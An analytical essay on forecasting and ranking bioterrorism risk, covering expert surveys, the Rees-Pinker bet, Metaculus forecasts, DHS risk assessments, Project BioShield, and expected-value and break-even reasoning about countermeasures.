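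Carl Bialik of *The Wall Street Journal*, an early critic, argued in 2005 that arms experts are naturally biased toward overstating risk, since a greater risk makes their expertise more valuable. This is plausible, but such a bias could explain almost any high estimate, and knowing about it doesn't help us decide how far to correct one. Comparing the estimate with what later happened is a better check.

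No attack of the kinds in the survey had occurred when Booker and colleagues wrote, nearly twenty years later, and they conclude that the experts predicted poorly. They argue in part that anyone who gave a 55 percent chance for a five-year period would have had only a 4 percent chance of seeing four such periods without an attack, and that most experts should have answered below 10 percent. This judgment is too harsh on most of the experts. Lugar asked only about the first five years and the first ten, so an expert who gave 15 percent for 2005 to 2010 made no forecast for 2020 to 2025. The median expert on the biological question gave an 80 percent chance of no major attack in ten years, and none occurred. The lack of attacks in that decade is strong evidence against answers of 90 percent and refutes answers of 100 percent.

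### "More likely than not" by the end of 2013

The commission that wrote of a ticking clock, led by former senators Bob Graham (chair) and Jim Talent (vice chair), had made a bolder forecast a year earlier. In its December 2008 report, *World at Risk*, the commission judged it "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. Furedi counted this warning as precautionary. It covered every kind of weapon of mass destruction, though people often remember it as a prediction of a biological attack. The commission separately said that terrorists were more likely to obtain and use a biological weapon than a nuclear one.

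A chance above 50 percent over five years implies a yearly risk of about 13 percent or more, which is high for such a rare event. In its progress report, the commission noted that the Director of National Intelligence had publicly agreed with the forecast, and that dozens of government reports and expert panels had warned of biological weapons. This is only weak support for the forecast, because neither fact shows how many groups were trying, how often such attempts succeed, or how the commissioners got from those figures to a probability above one half. The people involved were also familiar with one another's views. Graham Allison, a former assistant secretary of defence who sat on the commission, had been one of the experts in Lugar's survey.

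The progress report also cited an intelligence study projecting that a single release of anthrax could kill more Americans than the Second World War. This is an estimate of vulnerability, in Leitenberg's sense, and gives no reason to expect an attack by 2013 rather than much later.

The forecast was also conditional: it applied "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency". Such a warning may prevent what it warns of, and it would be foolish to count it as wrong if it does. If a doctor tells a patient that she will probably have a heart attack within five years unless she stops smoking, and she stops and stays well, the doctor has made no mistake. But the condition can also be used to excuse a bad forecast. If the date passes without the predicted event, defenders of the forecast can say that the world must have acted decisively enough.

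We can check roughly whether governments acted, because the commission had broken its advice into 13 recommendations and 49 specific actions. In October 2009 it found that the US government had taken some of the decisive and urgent steps it wanted, but that these had not kept pace with the danger. By the commission's own account, the condition for the forecast still held almost a year into the five-year forecast period. Anyone who credits the warning with preventing an attack has to argue that governments caught up afterwards.

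They would also have to point to actions that could have prevented an attack. Much of what the commission wanted, such as the ability to make vaccines and treatments quickly, would save lives after an attack had begun, whereas the forecast was about whether an attack would happen at all. The commission did argue that good preparation would deter terrorists by making an attack less worthwhile. But if deterrence worked perfectly, it would leave no foiled plots or arrests, and an outsider could not tell it from a threat that had always been small. The quiet New Year after the millennium bug warnings was ambiguous in the same way. A commission could avoid much of this ambiguity by giving two probabilities of an attack, one if governments carry out a named list of measures by a certain date and one if they do not.

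The forecast also set no minimum number of deaths, which left room for dispute about what would count. In April 2013 two brothers killed three people with pressure-cooker bombs at the Boston Marathon, and federal prosecutors charged the surviving brother with using a weapon of mass destruction, a term that American criminal law applies to ordinary bombs. The same month someone posted letters containing ricin, a plant toxin, to President Obama and a US senator. Few people would say the commission had either event in mind, and Booker and colleagues did not count them as attacks of the kind in Lugar's survey. But a determined defender could claim that the forecast came true twice that month. Specifying "an attack with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon that kills at least 100 people" would have clearly excluded both events.

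### The bet between Rees and Pinker

Rees, who had been writing about the hazards of biotechnology since 2002, did put a date on his fears. On Long Bets, a website where people stake money on predictions, he bet that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period beginning before the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. Pinker took the other side in 2017. The stake was $400, with the winnings going to charity, and Rees says he fervently hoped to lose.

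His reason was that the number of people able to cause a disaster was growing quickly. In his original argument, which the science writer Matt Ridley quotes in *The Spectator*, Rees expected that by 2020 "thousands – even millions" of people would be able to do so, including "individual weirdos" with the outlook of people who write computer viruses. He thought governments would enforce safety rules about as well as they enforce drug laws. He also held that averages are a poor guide because in biotechnology, as in finance, one sudden loss can wipe out many years of gradual gains.

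Pinker agreed that such catastrophes are not astronomically unlikely. His case, as he and Rees later set it out together, was that people reward pessimists for seeming serious, that predictions of doom are easy to make and have always proved false, and that the odds are against any specific, extreme event that has never happened before. He also argued that very few people want senseless destruction, and only a fraction of them have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a dangerous virus.

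The claim that doomsday predictions have all failed is weak evidence, since no one would survive to record the most extreme ones coming true. The argument about numbers is stronger, and it shows where the two men differ. The formula for repeated years also works for many people in a single year. Suppose each capable person has a one in a million chance per year of causing a disaster, by malice or by accident. With 1,000 such people, the yearly risk of a disaster is 0.1 percent, and with a million it is 63 percent. "Thousands – even millions" covers nearly that whole range, so the risk depends mostly on which end is right and on whether skilled people are as likely to be reckless as anyone else.

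By the end of April 2020, the official death toll from Covid-19 had passed 200,000, and the blogger Bob Ostertag was already asking whether the pandemic was a bioerror and who would get the $400. The toll went far beyond one million within the period of the bet. Neither bettor had meant to include natural pandemics, so the result depended on where the virus had come from. When they conferred in the first week of January 2021, most experts thought it had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. But both men felt they could not dismiss a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and they immediately agreed to wait. That June they wrote that the bet might never be settled.

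According to Ridley, they agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if at least two of 11 named public health agencies stated by the end of 2024 that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Pinker (2024) explained in *Betting men*, a letter to the same magazine, that they had borrowed the test and the deadline from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast questions that are resolved by fixed rules. The matching question, Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), resolved No, so Pinker won under the rule they had agreed on.

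Pinker won, but shortly before the deadline he told Ridley that he put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6, which meant he thought he had probably lost the bet as he and Rees first wrote it. Rees also believed that the odds had shifted toward a leak. Ridley, who argues for the leak theory, complained that the rule tested whether agencies were willing to speak, and that most of the 11 had no interest in doing so. One of them, Public Health England, no longer existed.

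Three weeks after the deadline, the CIA announced that it now thought a leak likely, though with low confidence and no new intelligence, according to the American Society for Clinical Pathology (ASCP) news summary *CIA Now Says SARS-CoV-2 Is More Likely To Have Been Leaked* (2025). The CIA is not a public health agency, so its opinion would not have counted even if it had come in time. In June 2025, a World Health Organization expert group reported that most of the scientific data pointed to an animal origin, but that it could not get the data it needed to assess a leak (ASCP, *WHO Expert Group Unable To Determine Consensus Answer On COVID-19’s Origin*, 2025). The release of the pandemic diaries of Anthony Fauci, the former US infectious disease chief, revived the argument in the summer of 2026, according to Carlson's *Animal spillover?* (2026).

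The original wager specified a number of casualties, a period and a date, which made it more precise than most public warnings, though Pinker called it "too-vague-to-settle". Neither man foresaw an event that plainly met the number and the date but whose cause stayed in doubt. Replacing the question about the cause with one about official statements made the bet decidable, but the result would not show what had caused the event, and Pinker wrote that "my winning the bet does not resolve the scientific question".

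### How much a miss proves

Metaculus has also asked its users about bioterrorism. In its *Pandemic series* (2016), they gave a 32 percent chance of an attack with a genetically engineered virus by 2020. They gave a 29 percent chance that a terrorist group would reportedly obtain a viable sample of a biological weapon, a 15 percent chance of a reported theft of a potential bioterror agent in the United States by 2020, and a 5 percent chance of an attack against crops or livestock by the same year. All four questions resolved No.

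The fact that none of the four events happened is some evidence that the forecasters were alarmists, but not much. If all four probabilities were exactly right and the events were independent, there would still have been a 39 percent chance that none of them would happen. If a sceptic had divided each probability by ten, that chance would have been 92 percent. The outcome was therefore about 2.4 times as likely on the sceptic's figures as on the forecasters'.

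The same calculation works for a single forecast, by comparing the probabilities that two people gave to what actually happened. Metaculus' *Pandemic series* also had a question on a "significant" bioterror attack by 2025, to which 132 users collectively gave 50 percent. Suppose a critic had said 5 percent and no such attack took place. The users had given that outcome a 50 percent chance and the critic 95 percent, so the result favours the critic by 95 to 50, or 1.9 to 1. A reader who had trusted both equally beforehand should now be about 66 percent confident that the critic had the better estimate. Pushing the odds past 20 to 1 would take five such results in a row from separate periods, or 25 years if each period lasts five years.

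An attack would have been far more informative, favouring the 50 percent forecast over the 5 percent one by 10 to 1. A critic of bioterrorism warnings can therefore gain a little credibility each year without an attack, then lose all of it after a single one. This is fair, since someone who says 5 percent is claiming that an attack would be a considerable surprise.

At lower probabilities, years without an attack provide almost no evidence about which estimate is right. If one expert puts the annual probability at 1 percent and another at 0.1 percent, a year without an attack favours the second estimate by about 1.01 to 1, although the first expert thinks the danger is ten times as great and might reasonably spend ten times as much on it. When Booker and colleagues combined the answers to Lugar's nuclear question with the absence of any attack, the average estimate for a five-year period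 similarly fell only from 16.4 percent to 12.8 percent. They offered this only as an illustration because they did not trust the survey enough to rely on it.

Some forecasters use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If one person says 5 percent on each of twenty questions, another says zero on each, and exactly one of the events occurs, the first averages 0.0475 and the second averages 0.05. The scores are close even though 5 percent was the best single number anyone could have given for all twenty questions, and the second person ruled out a disaster that happened. The Brier score is therefore of little use for judging who should advise a government on rare catastrophes, unless it covers a very large number of questions.

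Wording affects the estimates as well as the scores. About as many Metaculus users made forecasts for a "devastating" attack by 2025 as for a "significant" one, but the median answer to the "devastating" question, by Anthony in *Pandemic series*, was 15 percent, less than a third of the median for the "significant" one. Lugar's experts had to decide how many deaths were "numerous", and some of the spread in their answers may come from people who agreed about the danger but pictured different attacks. Metaculus' *Will synthetic biological weapons infect 100 people by 2030?* (2019) avoids that problem by stating a number, and users gave it 25 percent.

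Forecasters can learn faster by predicting the steps that would come before an attack, as they do in the questions about thefts and samples. If terrorists are making progress, these steps should be more common than attacks, so a few years of forecasts would be more informative. But the steps are also easier to hide than attacks. An unreported theft looks the same as no theft, and a question about *reported* thefts partly measures how carefully laboratories keep count.

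## Ranking biological threats by consequence alone

Experts can differ tenfold about the yearly chance of an attack, and decades may pass before anyone can tell who was closer. A government may therefore prefer to rank threats without using probabilities. Officials list the agents that worry them, describe a serious attack with each one, estimate how many people it would harm, and put the agents in order of harm. This requires very little knowledge of what terrorists are doing, but it can produce the opposite order from a ranking by expected deaths, as with these three invented agents:

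| Agent | Deaths in a serious attack | Yearly probability | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| B | 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 |
| C | 500 | 1 in 50 | 10 |

A ranks first by consequence and C ranks last, but they swap places when the threats are ranked by expected deaths. An official who saw only the death tolls would think A was two thousand times as important as C, although C would kill ten times as many people on average.

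Neither ranking is enough to decide what to buy. If no drug works against C and a cheap one would save most of B's victims, the government should start with B. The probabilities are the least certain numbers in the table. If A's true annual probability were 1 in 50,000, its expected toll would be 20 deaths a year and it would lead both rankings.

### Material Threat Determinations

The Project BioShield Act of 2004 allowed the U.S. government to buy drugs and vaccines that companies had little commercial reason to develop. Before the government can use the programme's special fund against a particular agent, the Secretary of Homeland Security must determine that the agent presents "a material threat against the United States population sufficient to affect national security". The Act doesn't specify a probability, death toll or time period for this test. It tells the Secretary to use all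 relevant threat information, so officials could still estimate likelihood.

In *Crossing the Valley of Death*, Vitko (2005), a Homeland Security official, explained to a Senate subcommittee how the department assessed whether a biological agent was a material threat. Intelligence agencies supplied what they knew about terrorists' capabilities, plans and intentions. But since "lack of intelligence on a threat does not mean lack of a threat", scientists also judged whether a terrorist could feasibly obtain, produce and spread the agent. Analysts used this information to build a plausible, high-consequence scenario and estimate how many people it would expose. If the consequences were large enough, the Secretary issued a Material Threat Determination.

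Vitko's remark is true, but like Rumsfeld's about the absence of evidence, it doesn't account for how hard anyone has looked. Under this procedure, an agent could qualify as easily if years of surveillance had found no sign of terrorist interest in it as if nobody had investigated it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, later called the underlying studies "risk assessments". According to GAO's *National Preparedness* (2011), the Department of Health and Human Services objected because the studies did not estimate the probability that anyone would use the agent. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the studies described hazards. GAO acknowledged that the studies did not estimate this probability but kept the label.

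A determination allows a purchase but does not require one. The health department next estimates how many people would fall ill or die, decides whether a countermeasure is necessary, and checks which ones already exist. Before buying one, it must consider how much the stockpile needs and whether manufacturers can deliver it in time. The President must also approve the use of the fund. The Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* lists 11 biological agents with determinations by 2014, including those that cause anthrax, smallpox, Ebola and typhus. The government had used the fund to buy countermeasures against only three of them, so officials must have chosen among the 11 on other grounds.

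### The National Planning Scenarios

Ding's *Situation Awareness through Feature Recognition* describes how the Homeland Security Council and the Department of Homeland Security led the development of 15 National Planning Scenarios, 12 of them deliberate attacks. Four of the attacks were biological: anthrax, plague, contaminated food and foot-and-mouth disease, which affects livestock. A fifth biological scenario was a natural influenza pandemic. Planners assumed each event had occurred and worked out what responders would need. Those needs then guided decisions about money and technology.

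Leaving out probability does less harm here. A school can run a useful fire drill without knowing the chance of a fire. But deciding which emergencies to rehearse, and how much to spend preparing for each, does depend on how likely they are.

Ding writes that the scenarios generally reflected suspected terrorist capabilities. Leitenberg (2005) disputes this kind of claim in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*. Many official exercises had terrorists spreading plague or smallpox through the air, which Leitenberg considered far beyond the capabilities of any international group identified at the time. If Leitenberg was right, the plague scenario was not plausible in the near term.

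Later planners made some use of probabilities. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) examined 12 federal response plans and found that the department's risk assessments had directly informed two and indirectly informed seven others. Planners who used the assessments directly thought they were more accurate than the earlier planning assumptions.

### The event tree of 2006

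A 2004 presidential directive called for regular assessments of the biological threat. The first, the Department of Homeland Security's 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, covered 28 agents and assigned probabilities. The department borrowed its method, the *event tree*, from studies of nuclear reactor safety. Analysts divide a disaster into steps and give each possible outcome of a step a probability, which can depend on earlier steps. They then multiply the probabilities along a path to find the chance of that sequence.

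The real tree had 17 stages. The table reduces them to five steps, with invented figures for a single attempt by a terrorist group.

| Step | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of agent | Does the group choose this agent? | 1 in 5 |
| Acquisition | Does it obtain the agent without being caught? | 1 in 10 |
| Production | Does it make enough without being caught? | 1 in 5 |
| Release | Does it carry out the attack? | 1 in 2 |
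| Consequences | How many people die? | 10,000 |

The chance that an attempt completes every step on this path is 1/5 × 1/10 × 1/5 × 1/2, or 1 in 500, so each attempt adds 20 expected deaths. If a group makes such an attempt once every twenty years on average, the expected toll is one death a year. A ranking by consequence alone would use only the last row.

The fullest public account of the method is the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of its 2008 review. The method used 28 event trees, the smallest with 1,184 paths and the largest with 192,928. Once terrorists had chosen an agent, a typical path might have a probability of about one in ten billion and kill tens of thousands of people. Analysts added up the expected deaths across the paths to rank the agents. Experts, most of whom worked for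 the contractor Battelle, supplied the probabilities, including those for the terrorists' decisions.

### An attacker who can see the defences

The National Research Council committee that reviewed the assessment advised the government not to base decisions on it until the department had corrected it. The committee objected mainly to how the tree handled terrorists' choices. Unlike an earthquake, a terrorist can respond to defenses, for example by choosing a different agent after learning that a government has stockpiled a treatment for the first. The committee held that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". In the 2006 model, even a discovery that completely changed estimates of how deadly an agent was would not have changed the probability of terrorists choosing it.

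Suppose an attack with agent X would kill 10,000 people and an attack with agent Y would kill 8,000. Experts put the chance that attackers will choose X at 80 percent and Y at 20 percent, so the expected toll of an attack is 9,600 deaths. The government then buys a treatment that cuts X's toll to 1,000.

With fixed probabilities, the expected toll falls to 2,400 (80 percent of 1,000 plus 20 percent of 8,000), and the treatment seems to save 7,200 lives per attack. But if the attackers hear about the treatment and switch to Y, the toll is 8,000 and the treatment saves only 1,600 lives, so the estimate based on fixed probabilities is four and a half times the true figure.

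Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox, who both served on the committee, took the argument further in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). Terrorists can investigate their options before deciding, so they may act on information that the defender's experts lack. An expert might reasonably give each of ten plans a 10 percent chance of being chosen when the attackers know that nine would fail. Defences based on the expert's numbers may then protect mostly against plans that nobody intends to use.

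The committee proposed models in which the attacker responds to the government's defences. In one, the government chooses its defences, the terrorists observe them and pick the attack that best serves their aims, and the government then responds with the defences it has. The committee said this approach did not require predicting what terrorists would do and would give a conservative estimate of risk.

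That caution comes close to worst-case reasoning when it assumes a well-informed attacker who always finds the most damaging option. Real groups have performed much worse than that. Leitenberg reports that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent four years trying to produce biological agents and never obtained a virulent strain. An analyst can allow for adaptation without assuming competence by letting the attacker switch agents but keeping a high chance of failure at each later step. In the example, if attackers were only a tenth as likely to succeed with Y as with X, switching would be a poor choice for them and the treatment would prevent most of the expected deaths.

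### A ranking without a scale

The committee also found that the department had left the size of the risk out of its results. Analysts had reported each agent's share of the total expected deaths but not the total itself. In the table of invented agents, A would have about 6 percent of the risk, B 31 percent and C 63 percent. Those shares would stay the same if every probability were a thousand times lower, although a sensible budget would be very different. The committee gave the example of a cheap detector and better emergency procedures that together cut the expected harm from every agent by two-thirds, which would not have changed any figure in the department's results.

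The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation had made a related complaint in January 2008, that the department's process did not show how much to worry about bioterrorism compared with other infectious diseases or other kinds of terrorism. Officials need absolute figures, even rough ones, to make that comparison. The National Research Council's *The Critical Contribution of Risk Analysis to Risk Management and Reduction* recommends showing how each decision would change the frequency and size of the harm. It also describes the exceedance probability curve, which gives the chance that losses will exceed any given amount.

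Some of the other faults were plain mistakes. The department used a formula to estimate how many attacks a group would complete before being stopped. If each further attempt had a 90 percent chance of success, the formula gave 1.25 attacks, but the correct answer was 10. After the committee pointed out the error, the department's contractor offered a new formula, which gave 91. The committee chose the 90 percent figure only as an illustration, but the model multiplied deaths by the estimated number of attacks, so such an error could distort the whole ranking.

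The department had asked the committee to consider other ways of handling great uncertainty, including "possibility analysis", but the committee still judged probability theory suited to the task and saw no need to replace it. Yet the committee ranked bioterrorism by consequence in its report, calling it "arguably the most important homeland security challenge of our era" and supporting this by noting that a pandemic started by terrorists could cause millions of casualties.

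### Models of events that have never happened

A year later, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, questioned whether anyone could make such models reliable. The Defense Department had asked the group whether science could anticipate catastrophic terrorist attacks. *Rare Events* (2009) found that nobody had documented a credible way to do so. JASON argued that analysts cannot validate a predictive model of an event that has not occurred, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon". Terrorists make the problem harder because they adapt to the plans against them. Some people had urged the government to relax normal scientific standards because the threat was urgent, but JASON thought this was misguided.

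Applied strictly, this standard also counts against consequence rankings, since nobody can validate the death toll of an attack that has never happened. But scientists can test how well a drug works or how long a bacterium survives, whereas predictions of human behaviour, as JASON notes, are harder to make and to check. Analysts therefore have good reason to trust estimates of harm more than estimates of intent, but this doesn't justify leaving intent out.

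JASON recommended working on smaller questions that researchers can test. These could cover the steps that come before an attack, as the forecasting questions about thefts and samples do.

### How the assessment changed

The Department of Homeland Security promised to adopt all the committee's "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions. It issued new versions of the assessment in 2008 and 2010, and versions that combined biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats in 2008 and 2011. By then, according to GAO, analysts were estimating which actions an adversary was likely to pursue, partly from intelligence, and running millions of hypothetical attacks. That gives more weight to the adversary's aims, but it is not the same as modelling an attacker who reacts to each new stockpile.

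The studies behind the Material Threat Determinations also became more standardized. GAO found that the department had used at least four different procedures for consulting other agencies on the 17 studies it completed between 2004 and 2010. According to a later GAO report, the two departments signed a written plan in late 2012 for producing the studies.

By December 2020 the government had combined the two methods. According to *Department of Homeland Security (DHS)*, a page from PHEMCE, the interagency body that plans medical countermeasures, the department first ranks agents by relative risk in its integrated assessment. For the agents at the top, it then reviews the intelligence and models a "highly plausible" attack to estimate how many people would be exposed. The government now uses probability to help choose which agents to study in detail, and uses the estimated consequences to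 help decide how much medicine to order. This answers part of the criticism of the early determinations, though a relative ranking still cannot show whether the top agent is dangerous enough to justify the expense.

### Reasons to start with consequences

The best argument for starting with consequences is that medicines take years to develop and terrorists can change their minds much faster. A government that waits for evidence of a plot will have no medicines to hand out. The 2004 Act let the government commit to products that were up to eight years from approval, and Congress later extended this to ten. Sherman (2007), in *Avoiding the Plague*, concedes that some people have overstated how easily terrorists could cause mass casualties with biological weapons, and that many groups may not want to, but still thinks it prudent to plan on the assumption that at least one group will become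 both able and willing.

Such an assumption is useful for designing a response, but using it to decide how much to spend repeats the mistake in the one percent doctrine. The long delay is a reason to estimate the probability of an attack ten years from now rather than today, and to give some weight to groups that do not yet exist.

Poor intelligence is another reason for caution about probabilities. Vitko told the senators that some key quantities were uncertain by factors of ten to a hundred. In the first table, raising A's probability tenfold and cutting C's to a tenth would give A ten expected deaths a year and C one, reversing their order. But Vitko's examples included how much of an agent it takes to infect someone and how long the agent survives in air, food or water. Those uncertainties affect the death toll, so they make a ranking by consequence uncertain too. An official who distrusts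 every probability can calculate the break-even probability, at which a measure's expected benefit equals its cost.

Some countermeasures are worth having even if no attack ever comes. Sherman favours broad-spectrum drugs, which work against many diseases, partly because they might help against an unforeseen engineered agent. Ebola and plague also occur naturally, so a treatment for either could save lives even without an attack. Smallpox no longer exists in nature, but its vaccine still proved useful in 2022, when the United States gave one of the stockpiled types to people at risk of mpox, a related disease. The argument is weaker for anthrax, which rarely infects people naturally in the United States.

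### When almost any agent qualifies

The main objection to a consequence test is that it excludes too little. "Sufficient to affect national security" sets no numerical threshold, and the anthrax letters closed congressional offices although they killed only five people. Analysts also choose the size of the attack they model. If a release in one building would not do enough harm, they can imagine one across a city, or in several cities at once. Requiring scenarios to be plausible limits this only if someone is willing to call some of them too unlikely, which is a rough judgment of probability.

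Some agents would harm few people even in a skilled attacker's hands, so the objection goes too far if it means that the test excludes nothing. A loose test is harmless if people use it only to choose which agents to study further, but it becomes a problem when money is short and someone has to choose among the agents that passed.

Comparing biological weapons with other dangers raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. In January 2005 the Senate majority leader, Bill Frist, called the biological threat the greatest existential threat in the world. Leitenberg found that within ten days that April, people called at least five other dangers the most dire facing nations: nuclear terrorism, small arms, an attack on stored reactor fuel, an asteroid impact, and a nuclear explosion high above the United States that would disable its electronics. Small arms were already killing an estimated 300,000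 people a year, while an asteroid could kill far more but might not arrive for millions of years.

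## Expected value and very small probabilities

To compare a constant cause of death such as small arms with a remote danger such as an asteroid by expected value, analysts multiply each harm by its probability. The result changes with the probability, which distinguishes this method from worst-case reasoning. The two can look similar because the remote danger sometimes has the greater expected harm.

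Suppose a country can keep a vaccine reserve for $700 million a year. A contagious attack would kill 500,000 people without the reserve and 400,000 with it. At $7 million a life, the 100,000 lives saved are worth $700 billion.

| Yearly probability of the attack | Expected benefit per year | Worth $700 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $7 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $700 million | Breaks even |
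| 1 in 10,000 | $70 million | No |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $700,000 | No |

If the probability is 1 in 500, the benefit is $1.4 billion a year and the country should buy the reserve, even though there is about a 90 percent chance that it will not need the vaccine in the next fifty years. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, it should spend the money on something else. Someone who reasons from possibility alone has the same reason to buy in all four rows.

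### The break-even probability

The probability at which a measure's expected benefit equals its cost is:

break-even probability = *C* / (*L* × *R*)

*C* is the yearly cost, *L* is the loss from an attack, and *R* is the share of that loss the measure would prevent. For the reserve, *C* / (*L* × *R*) is $700 million / ($3.5 trillion × 0.2), or 1 in 1,000. Mueller and Stewart explained the method in Slate using the example of a dangerous bend in a road. Warning signs make an accident less likely and a crash barrier makes it less harmful, and both effects count towards *R*.

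An official who uses the formula only needs to judge whether the probability is above or below the threshold. If experts' estimates run from 1 in 20 to 1 in 200, they should all support buying the reserve despite the tenfold disagreement. If the estimates run from 1 in 300 to 1 in 5,000, the disagreement affects the decision, and it may be worth paying to narrow it. The other two numbers in the formula can also be wrong. If the reserve would save only 5 percent of the victims, the threshold rises to 1 in 250.

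### When a vaccine also kills

Smallpox vaccine occasionally kills the people who receive it, so a government that vaccinates before an attack accepts that some people will die in order to prevent deaths that might never occur. In *A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2003), Bozzette and colleagues asked how likely an attack would have to be for vaccinating in advance to save more lives than it took. They modelled several attacks and compared this policy with waiting for an attack, then isolating patients and vaccinating their contacts. Under the second policy, they expected 300 deaths after an attack on a building and 54,729 after the worst modelled attack on an airport.

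Vaccinating health workers against smallpox in advance would kill about 25 people nationally. It would save more lives than it took if the building attack were more than 22 percent likely, or if the worst airport attack were more than 0.2 percent likely. These thresholds imply that vaccination would save about 114 lives in the building attack (25 / 0.22) and about 12,500 in the airport attack (25 / 0.002). Because the threshold varies a hundredfold with the size of the attack, an official who knew only "the probability of a smallpox attack" could not use either figure.

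Vaccinating the public as well would raise deaths from the vaccine to 482. Even if this prevented every remaining death in the worst airport attack, the probability of that attack would have to exceed about 1 percent for public vaccination to save more lives on average than it took. Bozzette and colleagues concluded that the real threshold was much higher than the one for health workers. They favoured vaccinating health workers unless any attack was very unlikely, and the public only if a national attack or several attacks were likely.

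The relevant probability covers the whole period in which the vaccine protects people. If protection lasted five years, a threshold of 0.2 percent would be about 0.04 percent a year.

The answer can also look different to one person deciding whether to get vaccinated. *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination* (2003) considers a 1 in 10 risk of an attack that causes 1,000 initial cases. In a population of 280 million, each person's chance of being one of those cases is only 1 in 2.8 million, while 482 deaths from the vaccine would mean a risk of death of at least 1 in 580,000 for each person vaccinated. This comparison leaves out people who catch smallpox later, but it shows why someone with no special exposure might refuse the vaccine even when an attack is fairly likely.

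### How many attacks would justify the budget?

Mueller and Stewart rearranged the formula to calculate how many attacks a year would justify American counterterrorism spending. In an article for Nieman Watchdog, they used the example of the car bomb that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010, which might have killed a dozen people and caused $100 million in losses. To be justified, the extra $75 billion a year would have had to prevent or protect against 1,667 such attacks a year, more than four a day. They appear to have assumed that the spending reduced losses by 45 percent, since 1,667 × $100 million × 0.45 is about $75 billion.

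The Cato Institute's *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2017) makes the same calculation in lives. It values a life at $15 million, a figure from a study for the Department of Homeland Security. At that value, the $72 billion the government spent on domestic counterterrorism in 2016 would have been worthwhile if it prevented about 4,800 deaths a year. Islamist extremists had killed about seven people a year in the United States since September 11.

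Those seven people died with the security measures in place, so we can't infer from that figure how many would have died without them. The count also begins just after an attack that killed nearly 3,000 people. Including that attack raises the average for 2001 to 2016 to about 190 deaths a year, still far below 4,800.

A security budget that fails a cost-benefit test as a whole may still include cheap measures that pass it. The probability of an attack was also much harder to judge just after September 11. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* reports that American intelligence then estimated that as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives were in the country. Spending justified by that estimate should have fallen as the estimate fell.

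Mueller and Stewart think officials made several errors in handling probability, which they list in an abstract that Schneier (2011) reproduced in *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis*. One was adding probabilities that they should have multiplied, as is done in an event tree. If an attack has three steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance of success, multiplying gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that the attack succeeds, while adding gives 3 in 10.

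### Why rare extremes can dominate

If September 11 is included, that day accounts for about 97 percent of the deaths in that sixteen-year total. Losses like these are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large ones are rare but still common enough to affect the average noticeably. Human height is not heavy-tailed, because no single person could noticeably change the average height of a city.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie use earlier research on biological and chemical terrorism, which found that an attack becomes about three times less likely for each tenfold increase in deaths. This is a *power law*, a pattern in which the ratio stays the same however large the attacks become. Since the deaths grow faster than the probability shrinks, each larger class of attack adds more to the expected toll than the one before. If the chance that an attack kills at least *x* people is 1/√*x*, the sums work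 out as follows:

| Deaths in the attack | Share of attacks | Contribution to average deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 90% | 9 |
| 100 to 10,000 | 9% | 90 |
| 10,000 to 1 million | 0.9% | 900 |
| 1 million to 100 million | 0.09% | 9,000 |

Fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks fall in the bottom row, but those attacks account for about 90 percent of the expected deaths. Someone who wants to save the most lives might therefore concentrate on preventing a kind of attack that has never happened, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie draw roughly that conclusion.

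The average depends on where the table stops. Without the bottom row, it would be about 1,000 deaths per attack instead of 10,000. No terrorist attack of any kind belongs in either of the bottom two rows, so the figures there depend on the assumption that a pattern found in small attacks continues unchanged. That pattern might not hold, since an attack that kills a million people requires different abilities from one that kills ten. Heavy tails are a good reason not to judge a danger by its typical year, but they also make the average depend on the largest attacks, for which there is the least evidence.

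### Three estimates of extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie extrapolated the curve to human extinction as one of three ways to estimate the risk from biological weapons. They describe the results as initial guesses.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's first model uses an informal survey taken at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes. The median participant gave a 2 percent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100 and a 0.05 percent chance that a natural one would. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use these figures as the ends of their range, although the lower one is for natural pandemics. They warn that the estimates were probably subjective and unreliable.

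The second model begins with a risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the yearly chance that an American laboratory accident would start a pandemic at between 0.002 and 0.1 percent. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include other countries. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would lead to extinction, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". This gives a yearly extinction risk of between 1.6 in 100 million and 8 in 10 million.

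The third estimate uses a power law. If there is one attack a year, the annual chance of an attack that kills more than five billion people is about 1 in 70,000. The paper assumes that a tenth of such attacks would cause extinction, so the annual risk of extinction from bioterrorism is 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for war gives 5 in 10 million. The terrorism figure looks too high even on the paper's own assumptions. The formula assumes that every attack kills at least one person, but only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents on the paper's list killed anyone. Counting only fatal attacks would make the estimate about forty times lower.

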